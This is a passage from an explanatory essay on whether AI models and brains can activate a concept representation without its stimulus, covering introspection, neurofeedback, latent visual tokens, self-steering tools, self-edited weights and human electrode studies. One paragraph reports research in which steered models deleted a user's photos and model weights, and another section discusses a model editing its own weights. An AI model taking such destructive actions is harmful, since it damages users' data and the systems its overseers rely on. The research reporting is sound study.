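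No developer is known to have trained a model for this ability, but it grows during ordinary training. In two OLMo models, S was between 0.09 and 0.23 early on and reached about 0.38 by the end of general training on text. Later training as assistants raised it only to about 0.40 and 0.42.

### Is the model just carrying the word forward?

All these prompts name the concept or something closely related to it. Attention could therefore carry information about purple from the word "purple" in the prompt into the activations of the copied sentence, even if the model did not follow the instruction.

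Lindsey accepts this as the likely reason the concept appears at all. The concept is stronger after "think about" than after "don't think about", and he suggests this is because the model tags parts of the text by how much attention they deserve. The mechanism probably developed for prompts that tell a model to talk about a topic, and the copying task may reuse it.

A small calculation shows how much a tag could do. Attention gives each earlier token a score and divides itself among them:

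share of attention = e^(score of the token) / (sum of e^(score) over all the tokens)

Suppose the word "purple" has a purple reading of 5, and a token in the copied sentence gives that word 2% of its attention. This transfers a reading of 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 to the token. Adding 2.3 to the attention score makes e^(score) about ten times as large, and subtracting 2.3 makes it about a tenth as large.

| Prompt | Change in score | Share of attention | Purple reading carried forward |
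|---|---|---|---|
| Only mentions purple | 0 | 2% | 0.10 |
| Tells the model to think about purple | +2.3 | 17% | 0.85 |
| Calls purple irrelevant | −2.3 | 0.2% | 0.01 |

One adjustable score is enough to produce the pattern in the experiments, without the model monitoring its own activations. Tags of different strengths could also explain how models follow a scale from 1 to 4. The explanation fits the findings that models with under a billion parameters show the effect and that OLMo had most of its control before instruction tuning. But this evidence is indirect. To confirm the explanation, researchers would have to find the attention heads responsible and show that the gap disappears without them.

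Another possibility is that the model is storing its task. To follow the instruction "think about citrus fruits" until the end of a sentence, it has to keep the instruction available, and a record of that instruction includes citrus fruits. The model could store this record without thinking about the fruits as instructed. The J-lens results give some support for this, since words such as "thinking" and "focused" appeared alongside the fruit, generally at earlier layers. A useful control would be to tell the model that it will have to answer a question about citrus fruits after copying the sentence. If the activation for citrus fruits rose just as much, the original result would show only that the model remembers its task.

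The arithmetic is harder to explain as copying, because attention can't turn "3² − 2" into "seven" on its own. The model might calculate the answer while reading the prompt, and attention could then carry it forward. But the order in which "nine" and "seven" appeared at a single copied token suggests that at least part of the calculation happened there.

A task can also make a word appear in the J-lens when the prompt doesn't contain it. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read the same passage after different questions. "Past" appeared in the J-lens when the question was about when the events took place, but never when the model had to predict the next word, even though that prediction required the past tense. The passage itself was in the past tense, though, so the prompt still contained evidence of the concept.

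The concept can still be active under either explanation. If attention raises the purple reading when the model is given a grey square, the network has activated the concept by its own processing, with nothing purple in the image. That counts as "without external input" in the weaker sense, which allows a prompt to name the colour. In the toy network, attention would be a second path to N that starts from a word instead of a pixel. The explanations do cast doubt on the idea that the model recognises its own state and adjusts it, and testing that requires a target without a name.

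### Raising a score without knowing what it measures

Neurofeedback, in which the model tries to change a score computed from its activations, provides such a target. People can learn to control even a single neuron this way. In the two earlier studies of language models, Ji-An and colleagues' models succeeded with labelled examples to learn from, but Aoki and colleagues' models, limited to one fixed sentence, showed no reliable control.

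Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, combined both designs to find out why. They distinguish three ways a model could move its score. It could learn from the scores which sentences work, as an outsider could. It could choose sentences by consulting its own activations. Or it could change how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it. Only the last two would be control over its own activity.

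They used 42 scores. Six came from probes for concepts such as sentiment and truthfulness. The others were chosen to be hard to guess from the text, such as how far the activations lie along a random direction, or how sharply they change direction from one token to the next. Each score was scaled so that 100 points is the distance between the 1st and 99th percentiles for ordinary sentences.

In the first experiment, each model wrote a new sentence in each of 20 turns and tried to raise or lower the score. To measure how much the feedback helped, the researchers compared these sessions with others in which the scores were random numbers. By the last turn, Gemma 4 31B had moved its scores by 24 points in the intended direction and Qwen3.5 27B by 11. Three other models had moved theirs by at most one point in either direction.

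The researchers then had each model write sentences that were scored using another model's activations. The writer has no access to those activations, so this test measures how well it can do through skill at the task alone. Suppose a writer moves other models' scores by 15 points on average, and outsiders move its scores by 3 points more than they move the average model's. We would then expect it to move its own scores by 18 points, and only a larger effect would suggest that it had used private information. No model moved its own scores significantly more than expected. Gemma and Qwen moved the other models' scores about as much as their own, so they appear to have succeeded by learning which sentences work, even though the scores were supposed to be hard to guess.

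This comparison can't rule out that a model changes how it processes every sentence, because it could do that with other writers' sentences too. But sentences by the two least effective writers, Mistral Small 3.2 and OLMo 3.1 32B, didn't move any model's scores, including Gemma's and Qwen's. If Gemma could raise its scores substantially by processing a sentence differently, it should have done so with those sentences too.

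In the second experiment, the researchers fixed the sentence. They inserted it as the model's reply in each of 30 turns, so the model couldn't influence the score by choosing its words. They tested ten models with 40 sentences, and measured control as

control = (effect of real scores when told to raise) − (effect of real scores when told to lower)

where each effect is the difference from sessions with random scores. If real scores raise the reading by 1.5 points when the model has to raise it and by 0.5 when it has to lower it, control is 1.0. The 0.5 that both have in common cancels out, because it doesn't depend on what the model was trying to do.

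| Model | Control after 30 turns |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 1.8 points |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 1.1 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.4 points |
| Seven other models | Within 0.2 points of zero |

In the two Qwen models, the effect appeared within a few turns and lasted. It was the same whether or not the prompt explained how the researchers computed the score. In Gemma, the effect appeared only towards the end, and at the last turn it was present only when the prompt included the explanation.

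These results largely reconcile the earlier studies. Much of the success of Ji-An and colleagues' models probably came from finding suitable sentences, as Aoki and colleagues suspected. But some models have a little control even when they can't choose the words. A study of four models could easily miss effects of 0.4 to 1.8 points that appear in three models out of ten.

The neurofeedback effect is tiny compared with the effect an instruction that names the concept can have. If the scores of ordinary sentences follow a bell curve, 100 points is about 4.7 standard deviations, so Qwen3.6 27B's 1.1 points is roughly 0.05. In Kowalski and colleagues' benchmark, telling the same model to think about a named concept raised the concept's activation by 3.27 standard deviations. The comparison is rough, because the benchmark uses concrete words and the best layer for each model, while the neurofeedback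 result is an average over 42 mostly obscure scores. But it suggests that most of the instruction's effect comes from naming the concept.

The two abilities also don't seem to go together. Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B have some control over unnamed targets but are among the lower scorers on the benchmark, at 0.136 and 0.249. Qwen3.5 9B scored higher, at 0.456, but was one of the seven models that showed no control in the fixed-sentence experiment. Only a few models were in both studies, so this could be chance. Another possible explanation is that following a named instruction relies on attention to the name, while neurofeedback relies on something else.

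Baldelli and colleagues don't yet know how a score in the text changes the way a model processes the sentence. They also can't rule out that random scores affect a model differently depending on whether it is told to raise or lower them, which could create a small difference even without any control. All ten models have 9 to 32 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better.

A model can also fail at neurofeedback for reasons other than a lack of control. It has to discover which internal change raises the score before it can repeat that change, and 30 turns with the same sentence give it little variation to learn from. Explaining the score may not help much, because knowing that it measures a random direction gives the model nothing to think about. Purple would be a fairer target, because a model already has many ways to evoke it and might find one by chance, but none of the 42 scores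 measured a colour.

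## What would a model need to activate the unit on its own?

Telling a model to think about a concept works mostly because the instruction names the concept. When the concept wasn't named, the models in the neurofeedback experiments had almost no control over their activations. A model can also affect itself by reading its own output, calling software that steers it, or changing its weights. Whichever method mAIry used, it would need four things to activate its purple node.

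A model needs a way to pick out the right unit and a way to change that unit's activation (write access). mAIry picks out the unit by identifying its node, but a model doesn't always have to know where the unit is. When attention carries the word "purple" forward, for example, connections formed in training lead to the right direction. The toy network lacks write access.

The model also has to activate the unit at the right strength. The toy network prints "purple" only once N passes 0.2, and no real pixel raises N above 1.0, so the useful range is 0.2 to 1.0. Finally, something has to start the process. If a prompt starts it, the model is carrying out a request. For a model acting entirely on its own, the trigger would come from its own processing, such as a plan to test its purple node.

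### Writing a word or drawing a picture

A model can most easily affect its own activations through its output. A language model can write the word "purple", and a model that can make images could draw a purple square and take the image as input. We could give the toy network a screen, have it display the pixel (0.7, 0.1, 0.8) and point its camera at the screen. N would then be 0.3, as for any other purple pixel.

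This way, the model doesn't have to work out the location or strength itself, because the network processes the screen as it would any picture. But mAIry would then be seeing, in the ordinary way, a purple flower it had made, which is neither of the methods in *mAIry's room*. Writing the word probably wouldn't be enough, since mAIry has seen no purple pictures that could teach it to connect the word with the node. Even in a model that has learned the connection, the word may activate only part of the concept. When Claude had to imagine that JavaScript code was Python, the word "Python" became available, but the rest of the pattern for Python code stayed almost unchanged.

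Making images doesn't guarantee that a model can use them either. In *Machine Mental Imagery*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested two models that can produce images between passages of text, Anole and MVoT, on planning routes through mazes. Anole solved 1% of the mazes and MVoT 11%, while a model trained only to give the answers solved 72%. The models also differ in other ways, so the images may not explain the gap.

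### Working out the right input

mAIry can predict which stimuli would activate its node, so it could calculate a suitable input and feed it to itself. For N to be 0.3, the pixel has to satisfy

R + B − 2G = 1.3

Many pixels do, and they don't all look purple.

| Pixel | R, G, B | N |
|---|---|---|
| Purple | 0.7, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Crimson | 1.0, 0, 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bluish violet | 0.3, 0, 1.0 | 0.3 |

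mAIry therefore can't reproduce the state that a purple flower would cause just by knowing the node and its weights. It also has to know which of these pixels a purple flower produces, which it could work out from its knowledge of light and cameras. Activation maximisation would be a poor substitute because it pushes the pixel towards a glaring magenta.

The calculation alone doesn't activate N. If mAIry worked out the answer in writing, the units that handle arithmetic would be active, and the "0.3" it wrote would only describe N's activation. If it tested candidate pixels on a copy of its network, the copy's N would become active while mAIry's own N stayed at 0.

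To activate its own node, mAIry has to put the three numbers into its lowest units, which is Armstrong's more modest method. The node then automatically activates at a realistic strength and, as in the earlier examples, nothing conflicts with the green path.

Ordinary language models can't activate the unit on their own, because they can only choose among tokens, and each token has a fixed numerical code. They would need a way to feed arbitrary numbers back into their lowest layer.

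### Feeding internal states back

Some recent vision-language models have such a path. Normally, a transformer uses its final residual stream, h, to choose a token, and the next step begins with that token's code. All the other information in h is lost from the input to the next step, although attention can still reach some of what earlier layers computed. In latent visual reasoning, the model sometimes skips the choice of a token:

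ordinary step: next input = code for the token chosen from h
latent step: next input = h

The lists of numbers that the model feeds back in this way are called latent visual tokens. They are supposed to work like mental images, which the model can use without drawing them.

To build one of these models, Mirage, Yang and colleagues first made a helper image for each training problem, such as the maze with red arrows along the correct route. They had the model turn the image into features, which they averaged into a few vectors. They then trained the model to produce similar vectors at the right point in its reasoning, alongside the written steps. Next, they stopped comparing its vectors with those from the helper image and trained the model only on the text, while it used latent tokens of its own. They could then add reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers.

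On the maze task, Mirage was right 76% of the time when trained to answer directly, compared with 72% for a model trained the same way without latent tokens. When the models also wrote out their reasoning, the scores were 58% with latent tokens and 47% without.

A model like this starts the process itself by producing a special token. Training determines the latent tokens' content and strength, so the model doesn't have to identify which units to activate. The latent tokens enter at the bottom of the language model, as the features of a real picture would, and affect every layer above, which is close to triggering low-level neurons. If a latent token encoded purple, mAIry could have its self-induced dream.

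### Do the latent tokens contain a picture?

It is doubtful that these tokens carry any visual information. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested four models by replacing their latent tokens with zeros, random noise, tokens from an unrelated picture, or correct tokens computed from the helper images. They also tested the models with the tokens removed. The table shows the percentage of right answers to questions that depend on a particular part of a picture.

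| Latent tokens | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn | Monet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 62 | 73 | 83 | 83 |
| Zeros | 59 | 76 | 82 | 85 |
| None | 60 | 78 | 82 | 83 |
| Correct ones | 63 | 77 | 83 | 86 |

The models did about as well without their mental images, which are made of latent tokens, as with them, and correct tokens hardly helped. Viveiros and colleagues trace this partly to the training data. The helper images were mostly enlarged parts of the original picture, so the model already had the information in them. When they covered the relevant part of the picture and retrained LanteRn, it scored 75% with correct tokens and 59% to 61% with uninformative ones. A model can therefore learn to use latent tokens when it needs the information in them.

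In another experiment, LanteRn could use a mental image that someone else supplied but couldn't make a useful one itself. The model was given pictures of a Tetris-like shape before and after a rotation, and had to choose the picture that showed a different shape rotated in the same way. The helper image showed the rotation. After training, the model chose correctly 86% of the time with correct tokens but only 33% with its own. Guessing would give 25%, and a version trained with blank placeholders scored 34%.

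The model's own tokens were nearly the same for every problem, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. When the researchers compared them with the correct tokens for all the problems, the closest match was the right one no more often than chance. If a model's tokens for a purple flower and a grey wall were this similar, the rest of the network could hardly use them to determine which colour to represent.

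Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, tested more directly whether latent tokens contain visual content. They collected the latent tokens that Monet produced while answering questions about pictures, then wrote 30 new multiple-choice questions about the same objects. Given only the latent tokens, Monet did worse than a model guessing from the text of the questions. Given the picture, it answered 76.67% correctly. Thirty questions is a small sample, and Monet might be unable to use its tokens outside their usual context, but the result agrees with the other tests.

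Li and colleagues then replaced each helper image in Monet's training data with a written description. A model trained on this data, which generates descriptions in words where Monet generates latent tokens, scored 4.0 percentage points higher than Monet on one set of detailed pictures and 4.9 points higher on another.

Accuracy is a coarse measure, because the probability of a model's answer can fall a lot without the answer changing. Luo, Dugad and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Imagery That Matters*, therefore measured that probability after removing, swapping or shuffling either the model's latent tokens or the written parts of its reasoning. In most cases, changing the text lowered the probability considerably more than changing the latent tokens. Latent tokens may still help a little by giving the model extra steps of computation, whatever their content.

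They blame the training objective. In the first stage, training checks whether the tokens resemble a helper image, and afterwards it checks only whether the text is right. At no point does it check whether the text depends on the tokens. Their remedy is to run the model twice on each example, once with its latent tokens visible and once with them hidden, and to penalise it if the predictions agree:

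loss = difference from a teacher − λ × difference from the predictions with the tokens hidden

The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the model that is also given the correct answer. It keeps the reasoning sensible. Without the teacher, the model could make its predictions differ by writing nonsense.

To test the result, the researchers disturbed the first block of latent tokens and let the model continue. This changed between 29% and 37% of the final answers, compared with 15% to 17% in a model without the new training. Accuracy fell by up to 9 percentage points in the model with the new training but did not fall in the other, which suggests that the first model's tokens contain something useful.

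The latent tokens need not encode a picture. The loss rewards any content that affects the text, so "turn left at the third square" would work as well as an image of the maze. For purple, a better test would be to train a probe on pictures of purple things and apply it to the latent tokens a model produces when it has to imagine a purple thing.

Software outside the model can also store internal states and restore them later. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) describes a system that records the activity of 310 emotion-related SAE features during an experience so that it can re-inject that activity later. This wouldn't help mAIry, because a recording can only restore a pattern that has been active before.

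### Giving a model the controls

Researchers can also let a model steer itself by turning concept directions into tools it can call. In *Machinic Psychopharmacology*, Black and Bloom (2026), working at the UK AI Security Institute, gave 40 such directions to two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The directions covered emotions, states of mind such as "focused", real and fictional drugs, honesty, sycophancy, goblins and the Golden Gate Bridge, but no colours. Each direction was the model's mean activation on about 150 stories told by a narrator in that state, minus its mean activation on a set of neutral stories.

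The researchers had found and labelled the directions, and their software added a direction whenever the model called the tool for it. They set each direction's default dose at the level where the model could best identify the direction before its text deteriorated. The model chose which tool to call, when, and at what dose.

In early runs, the models often steered themselves so strongly that they could no longer call the tool that cleared the steering, and they got stuck in repetitive and sometimes distressing loops. Black and Bloom added a monitor that cleared the steering the first time a model's text broke down and ended the session the second time. A model that steers itself therefore needs a way to stop that still works while the steering is on.

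The models first explored the tools freely. A placebo arm was identical except that the tools did nothing. Both models mostly chose "creative", "focused" and "curious", each about twice as often as any other direction. They often wrote as if intoxicated even when the tools did nothing, so a model's description of its state is poor evidence that the steering has worked. The smaller model chose negative directions, such as "melancholic", about three times as often with real steering as with placebo. The larger model showed no clear difference.

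The second experiment tested whether the models could identify a direction hidden behind a neutral label. The researchers steered the model while it processed a conversation in which a blank placeholder replaced its own text. They then turned the steering off and asked it to choose the direction from ten options. For comparison, they asked again after recomputing the earlier activations without steering. Access to the steered activations raised the probability of the right answer by 8.2 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 14.3 in Qwen3-32B, from a baseline of about 10%. The larger model had read a short essay arguing that models can introspect, which accounted for about 4.5 points of its gain. The models still couldn't identify some directions. When they could write freely under steering, access to the steered activations made almost no difference.

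For a model acting on its own, it matters most whether it uses the tools without being told to. In about 1,000 runs with school mathematics problems, neither Qwen3-8B nor Qwen3-32B used them when the choice was left open. When the prompt required the tools, both models used them almost every time, but this didn't help. Accuracy fell by up to 42 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and stayed at about 82% to 84% for Qwen3-32B.

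The models did use the tools in a third setting, where a simulated user rejected every answer, right or wrong, for five rounds. Qwen3-8B steered itself in about 10% of runs when the user was neutral or aggressive, and in 68% when the user was sarcastic. Qwen3-32B's rate stayed below 10% throughout.

Qwen3-8B's second most common choice under frustration was "dumbed_down", which it almost never picked in free exploration. Black and Bloom suggest it may work as an off switch under pressure. But the model had fewer directions to choose from in this setting, which makes an odd choice more likely. Its first call in each run also came before any steering, so that choice can only have been a response to the conversation and the tool's name.

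Most of this work was done at a hackathon in two or three days, with code written largely by AI, and Black and Bloom warn that parts of it are rough. The main results seem plausible, because 0% in ordinary tasks and 68% under frustration are too far apart to be noise, but the exact percentages may be inaccurate.

Sauers and colleagues ran a similar experiment in April 2026, as Black and Bloom acknowledge. They gave Kimi K2, a large Chinese open model, a tool that steered one of its own SAE features as soon as the model called it. Kimi could call the tool any number of times. It then had to ignore the emotional content of the text, compare its state with and without steering, and give a single score from 0 to 100. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) reports that the same research found traces of short interventions in the activations hundreds of tokens later. Such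 traces could let a model compare the two states after the steering has stopped.

Berg and Kaiser tested whether the effect of steering can itself prompt a model to act. They built a direction from passages about pleasant and unpleasant feelings and applied it to OLMo-2-32B as an unexplained "adjustment". They then gave the model one tool to apply the adjustment and another to clear it. When the adjustment was unpleasant and at full strength, the model cleared it on about 35% of turns, compared with about 7% for random directions and 4% to 5% for pleasant ones. It seldom applied the pleasant version, doing so at the first opportunity in 13.5% of 200 conversations, and in 10% of conversations where the researchers had imposed no steering.

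This could be an internal state starting an action, but the model could also be responding to its own gloomy text. Berg and Kaiser ruled out the second explanation in another experiment, in which the model chose between two places after reading fixed descriptions of them, so steering could not change the text. Steering the model while it processed one of the descriptions still affected the later choice in five of seven models. The effect was about as large when the description was of someone else's visit, so the models seem to have treated the steering as information about the place, not as a state of their own.

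Other unpleasant directions may affect models differently. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) had models choose between two buttons while a direction for pain was active. Steered and fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models pressed buttons that deleted a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% without steering. The models did this even when they got nothing in return, so the researchers think the direction disrupts a model's avoidance of harm more than it makes the model try to escape. Steering can therefore change a model's choices for reasons that have little to do with seeking or escaping a state, which makes its later tool calls hard to interpret.

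Using a steering tool is like the brain surgery that Armstrong allows a fully self-modifying mAIry, except that someone else has built and labeled the tool, so the model doesn't have to find the unit itself. A tool named "purple" would also put the word into the model's input, so an experiment with it would need a placebo arm too. The tool would be difficult to make for mAIry. The usual method needs examples of the concept, and running purple pictures through mAIry's network would activate the node. The tool's makers would have to work out the direction from the network's weights instead.

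### Editing the weights

A model with access to its own weights could try to switch the node on for good. The simplest edit would be to raise N's bias. The bias is −1.0, so raising it by 1.3 gives

N = max(0, R + B − 2G + 0.3)

| Pixel | N before the edit | N after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Purple | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Grey | 0 | 0.3 |
| White | 0 | 0.3 |
| Pure red | 0 | 1.3 |
| Pure green | 0 | 0 |

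Grey now produces an activation of 0.3, as purple did before, and the network prints "purple" for it. The network also prints "purple" for white and red. An activation of 0.3 no longer indicates purple, because every pixel whose red and blue add up to at least twice its green now reaches 0.3.

mAIry could correct the later unit that triggers the word. If it lowered that unit's bias by 13, so that S = max(0, 10N − 15), the network would name every pixel as it did before the edit. But N's activation of 0.3 for grey would then have no effect on S. What N represents depends on how later units use it, so mAIry can't make grey count as purple inside the network and keep naming grey correctly.

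Further training would also counteract the first edit. Suppose mAIry is still learning and gets an error signal of −1 at S for calling a grey pixel purple. With a step size of 0.1, the weight between N and S changes by 0.1 × (−1) × 0.3 = −0.03. In the earlier example, a purple pixel with an error signal of 1 changed this weight by +0.03. Raising the bias can therefore lead mAIry to learn the opposite of what Armstrong expects it to learn from the flower.

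A better edit would add a new input to N instead of changing its bias:

N = max(0, R + B − 2G − 1.0 + 1.3m)

Here m is the activation of another unit. When m is 0, N works as before. When m is 1 and the camera points at grey, N is 0.3 and the network prints "purple". Setting m back to 0 switches N off again. The edit lets mAIry activate its node at a suitable strength, and the node can still detect purple. The mismatch with the green path remains, as it would after any change to N alone.

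Something also has to activate the node m. If mAIry connected m to the units that respond to the word "purple", reading the word would activate it. mAIry could instead connect m to a part of the network that is active when it decides to imagine the colour, and then activate m without needing the word. It would have to edit its weights only once, and could then activate m through ordinary processing.

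## What happens in brains when a concept's cells fire without the stimulus?

People can picture a purple flower with their eyes closed, so their brains may already contain the kind of connection that mAIry would have to add to its network. People can also say what it was like when cells became active without their usual stimulus, a test that artificial networks don't allow.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from people with severe epilepsy, who spend a week or two in hospital with electrodes in their brains so that doctors can find where their seizures start. Researchers can use the electrodes to record from the brain or stimulate it, but doctors decide where to place them based on the patient's medical needs.

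### Stimulating a patch of colour cortex

*Perception Matches Selectivity in the Human Anterior Color Center* (Murphey, Yoshor and Beauchamp, 2008) describes the closest equivalent to clamping a purple unit, in a single patient. One of the patient's electrodes lay over a colour-selective area on the underside of the brain. The researchers had located this area with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. When they showed the patient images, the electrical signal at the electrode was larger for coloured images than for grey ones, and largest for blue-purple. They then passed a current through the same electrode with no image on display, and the patient saw a blue-purple colour.

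This site therefore responded most to blue-purple, and stimulating it was enough to make the patient report blue-purple. Testing whether the patient could see the colour without the site would require switching it off.

The match could also be a coincidence. In *Perceiving electrical stimulation of identified human visual areas*, a later study from the same laboratory, patients almost always noticed stimulation of V1, V2 and V3, the earliest visual areas of the cortex. They rarely noticed stimulation of later areas, such as one that responds strongly to faces. When they did, they described simple shapes and colours, much as they did for the early areas, and nobody saw a face. Seeing a colour is therefore weak evidence that the stimulated cells represent colour. The 2008 case depends on the patient having seen the site's preferred colour, which would happen by chance one time in six if stimulation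 were equally likely to produce any of six colours. Repeating the experiment at sites that prefer other colours would show whether the match was a coincidence.

In other studies, reviewed in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, some patients described faces or remembered scenes when researchers stimulated later visual areas, while others saw only flashes or spots of colour. The review suggests that these areas may depend on patterns of activity too complex to reproduce with a current applied at one spot.

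A clinical electrode a few millimetres wide covers hundreds of thousands of neurons, and its current affects many of them at once, regardless of what they respond to. In the toy layer with three concepts in two neurons, activating purple, wheel and flower together gave the same activations as an empty picture. Something similar could happen under an electrode if the cells there represent many different things. A current should make a patient see a specific colour only if most of the affected cells respond most strongly to that colour, and the recordings suggest that they did in the 2008 patient.

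### Cells that fire for an imagined picture

When a person imagines something, the brain activates the cells itself, without the stimulus. Kreiman, Koch and Fried (2000), in *Imagery neurons in the human brain*, recorded single neurons in nine patients who looked at two pictures, then closed their eyes and imagined the one the researchers specified. Science News reported in *Brain sets sights on mind's eye* that, of nearly 300 neurons, 14 had matching rises and falls in firing when a patient saw a picture and when they imagined it.

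These neurons were in the hippocampus, the amygdala and two neighbouring regions, according to Caltech's account of the study. Most of these areas are better known for memory and emotion than for vision, so the neurons might have responded to the thought of the picture rather than to its appearance.

Wadia and colleagues (2026), in *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects in human ventral temporal cortex*, recorded from an area that is important for recognising objects. They showed hundreds of images, including faces, animals, plants and small objects, to 16 patients and recorded more than 700 neurons in total. To describe the images, they ran them through AlexNet, the image classifier from the earlier experiments, and reduced its activations to 50 numbers per image. They could then predict a neuron's firing much as one measures a concept along a direction:

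firing rate = baseline + gain × (x · a)

Here x is the list of 50 numbers for the image, and a is the neuron's preferred direction, which the researchers call its axis. About 80% of the neurons that responded to images encoded them this way.

The formula lets us test whether imagining an object uses the same code as seeing it. Suppose we describe each image with only two numbers, and a neuron's axis is (0.6, 0.8). A bird at (1, 2) has a reading of 2.2, and a saxophone at (2, −1) has 0.4. The neuron's baseline is 5 spikes per second.

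| What the neuron does | Bird | Saxophone |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing, with a gain of 2 | 9.4 | 5.8 |
| Imagining, if the same code returns with a gain of 1 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Imagining, if the effort only makes the neuron more active | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The results fit the middle row. Wadia and colleagues recorded 107 neurons with an axis during the imagery task. Of these, 43 became active again, and they fired in proportion to the imagined object's reading along the axis. The researchers could reconstruct the imagined objects from this activity, which Caltech's *Imagine That* (2026) describes as a first for such studies.

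The commentary *A neuronal basis for mental imagery* (Fleming and Dijkstra, 2026) adds that a code based on visual features explained the activity better than one based on meaning, which addresses the main doubt about the 2000 study. In Claude, by comparison, the instruction to imagine JavaScript as Python activated little more than the word, though the code Claude was reading conflicted with the instruction.

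The 40% is a rough estimate. Wadia's 2024 thesis, *How We Imagine*, found that about half of the neurons in this part of the brain became active during imagery, based on a smaller dataset from 12 patients. Fleming and Dijkstra think 40% is probably a lower bound, partly because noise in the recordings can hide a response. The 2000 study found only about 5%, but it counted all recorded neurons, including many that may not have responded to any of the pictures.

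Imagining an object doesn't fully reproduce the state of seeing it. A classifier could tell the two apart from the activity of a small number of neurons. Researchers don't yet know whether the brain uses this difference to keep imagination separate from perception, or where the signal that starts the reactivation comes from.

Reactivation may also be possible without a mental image. Fleming and Dijkstra point out that people with aphantasia, who report no mental imagery, can activate similar brain areas and do tasks that seem to rely on them. The same code may return but not be accessed by other parts of the brain, or the code itself may differ slightly. Recording single neurons in people with aphantasia could help decide between the two.

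### Controlling a neuron on purpose

*On-line, voluntary control of human temporal lobe neurons* (Cerf et al., 2010) describes an experiment that gave 12 patients direct feedback about their neurons. The neurons were in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, and responded to particular people, places or things. Each patient saw a blend of two pictures that these neurons responded to, and had to make one of them clearer. A computer read the neurons' firing and adjusted the blend, so that more activity for one picture made it clearer and the other fainter. The patients could control the blend, often on the first attempt.

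In one example, the pictures were of Bill Clinton and George Bush. Caltech's *Controlling Individual Cortical Nerve Cells by Human Thought* quotes Koch's explanation that the instruction to think of Clinton excites the neurons for Clinton and suppresses those for Bush, without affecting most others. This is plausible, but the recordings did not trace the path from the instruction to the neurons. Both men were on the screen, so a patient might have succeeded partly by paying attention to one face. The experiment shows that patients could control how strongly a concept was active, but not that they could have activated the same neurons without the picture.

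In *Volitional control of individual neurons in the human brain*, Patel, Katz and colleagues (2021) removed both the name and the picture. They worked with 11 patients and chose one neuron for each of 17 sessions, mostly in the hippocampus or amygdala. They selected neurons that gave a clean signal and fired often enough, regardless of what those neurons might represent. The neuron's firing rate set the height of a square on a screen. The patient had to raise the square above a line and hold it there for half a second, with no advice on how to do it.

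Each trial continued until the patient succeeded, so a random burst of firing could end it. The researchers therefore checked whether patients improved. In 10 sessions, with seven of the patients, the neuron's average or peak firing rate rose significantly over at least 30 trials. This rise alone might not reflect improvement, because the researchers raised the line when a patient did well, and a higher line requires a higher peak. But while the line stayed in place, trials became shorter in these 10 sessions and not in the other seven sessions.

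The control was also specific to the chosen neuron. Of 116 neighbouring neurons, 101 showed no significant change in firing around the moment of success. In the successful sessions, the chosen neuron's firing became less correlated with its neighbours' firing.

A person can therefore learn to raise a single neuron's activity in under an hour without knowing what the neuron represents. Language models had almost no control over their scores when the target was unnamed. But the patients could watch the square move continuously, while the models received one score per turn, and the patients' brains could change their connections as they practised.

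### Producing a pattern for red

Decoded neurofeedback gives people a score for how closely their brain activity resembles a chosen pattern. In the first study of this kind, *Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation*, Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues (2011) trained people to produce, in their early visual cortex, a pattern for lines at a particular angle. The participants saw no such lines during training and didn't know what they were learning, but they became better at recognising lines at that angle.

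Amano, Shibata and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Associate Orientation with Color in Early Visual Areas*, used the method for colour. They first scanned volunteers' brains while showing them red, green and grey stripes, and trained a classifier to tell red from green using the activity in V1 and V2. The classifier was right about 70% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

Twelve of the volunteers then trained for three days. In each trial they looked at grey vertical stripes for six seconds and tried to regulate their brain activity to make a disk, shown a few seconds later, as large as possible. They didn't know that its size depended on the classifier's estimate of how likely it was that they were seeing red. This estimate was significantly higher on all three days than when they had looked at the same kind of stripes before training. None reported having red in mind.

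After the training, participants saw stripes with a faint tint, which varied in eight steps from green to red, and had to call each one red or green. Diagonal stripes served as the comparison, because the training shouldn't have affected them. At the tint where diagonal stripes looked neutral, the trained group called vertical stripes red significantly more often than half the time. Six people without the training showed no such difference between stripe directions. The effect was still present three to five months later.

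Since the participants had to choose between red and green, the result doesn't show that the grey stripes looked vividly red to them. A slight tint would be enough to produce these answers. They might also have learned to answer "red" for vertical stripes when unsure, although they never had to name a colour during training.

The participants may not have learned to produce red as such. Suppose the classifier subtracts the activity of cells that prefer green from that of cells that prefer red:

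likelihood of red = σ(red activity − green activity)

If red and green activity are both at 2, the likelihood is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 if red activity goes up to 3 or green activity goes down to 1, and the disk would grow by the same amount either way. Amano and colleagues found a sign of this ambiguity when horizontal stripes, which they hadn't used in the training, looked slightly green afterwards. They conclude that the training probably shifted the balance between red and green cells towards "red, not green". A version for purple would need a classifier that compares purple with many other colours, including red and blue.

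The training is also relevant to whether mAIry could activate its purple node by triggering lower-level neurons. When people saw real colours, activity in V4, a later area, helped predict how red the pattern in V1 and V2 was, but it hardly did so during the training. The pattern for red may therefore have stayed mostly in the early areas, or the effect in V4 may have been too small for the scanner to detect, since the participants produced a weaker signal than real stripes would. In the toy network, setting the lowest units always activates N, but a brain's later areas also depend on signals from elsewhere.

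These studies also suggest that brains can learn from activity without the stimulus. A person who had produced the pattern without ever seeing purple could therefore partly meet Armstrong's marker for the effects of seeing it for the first time.

### What carries over to artificial networks

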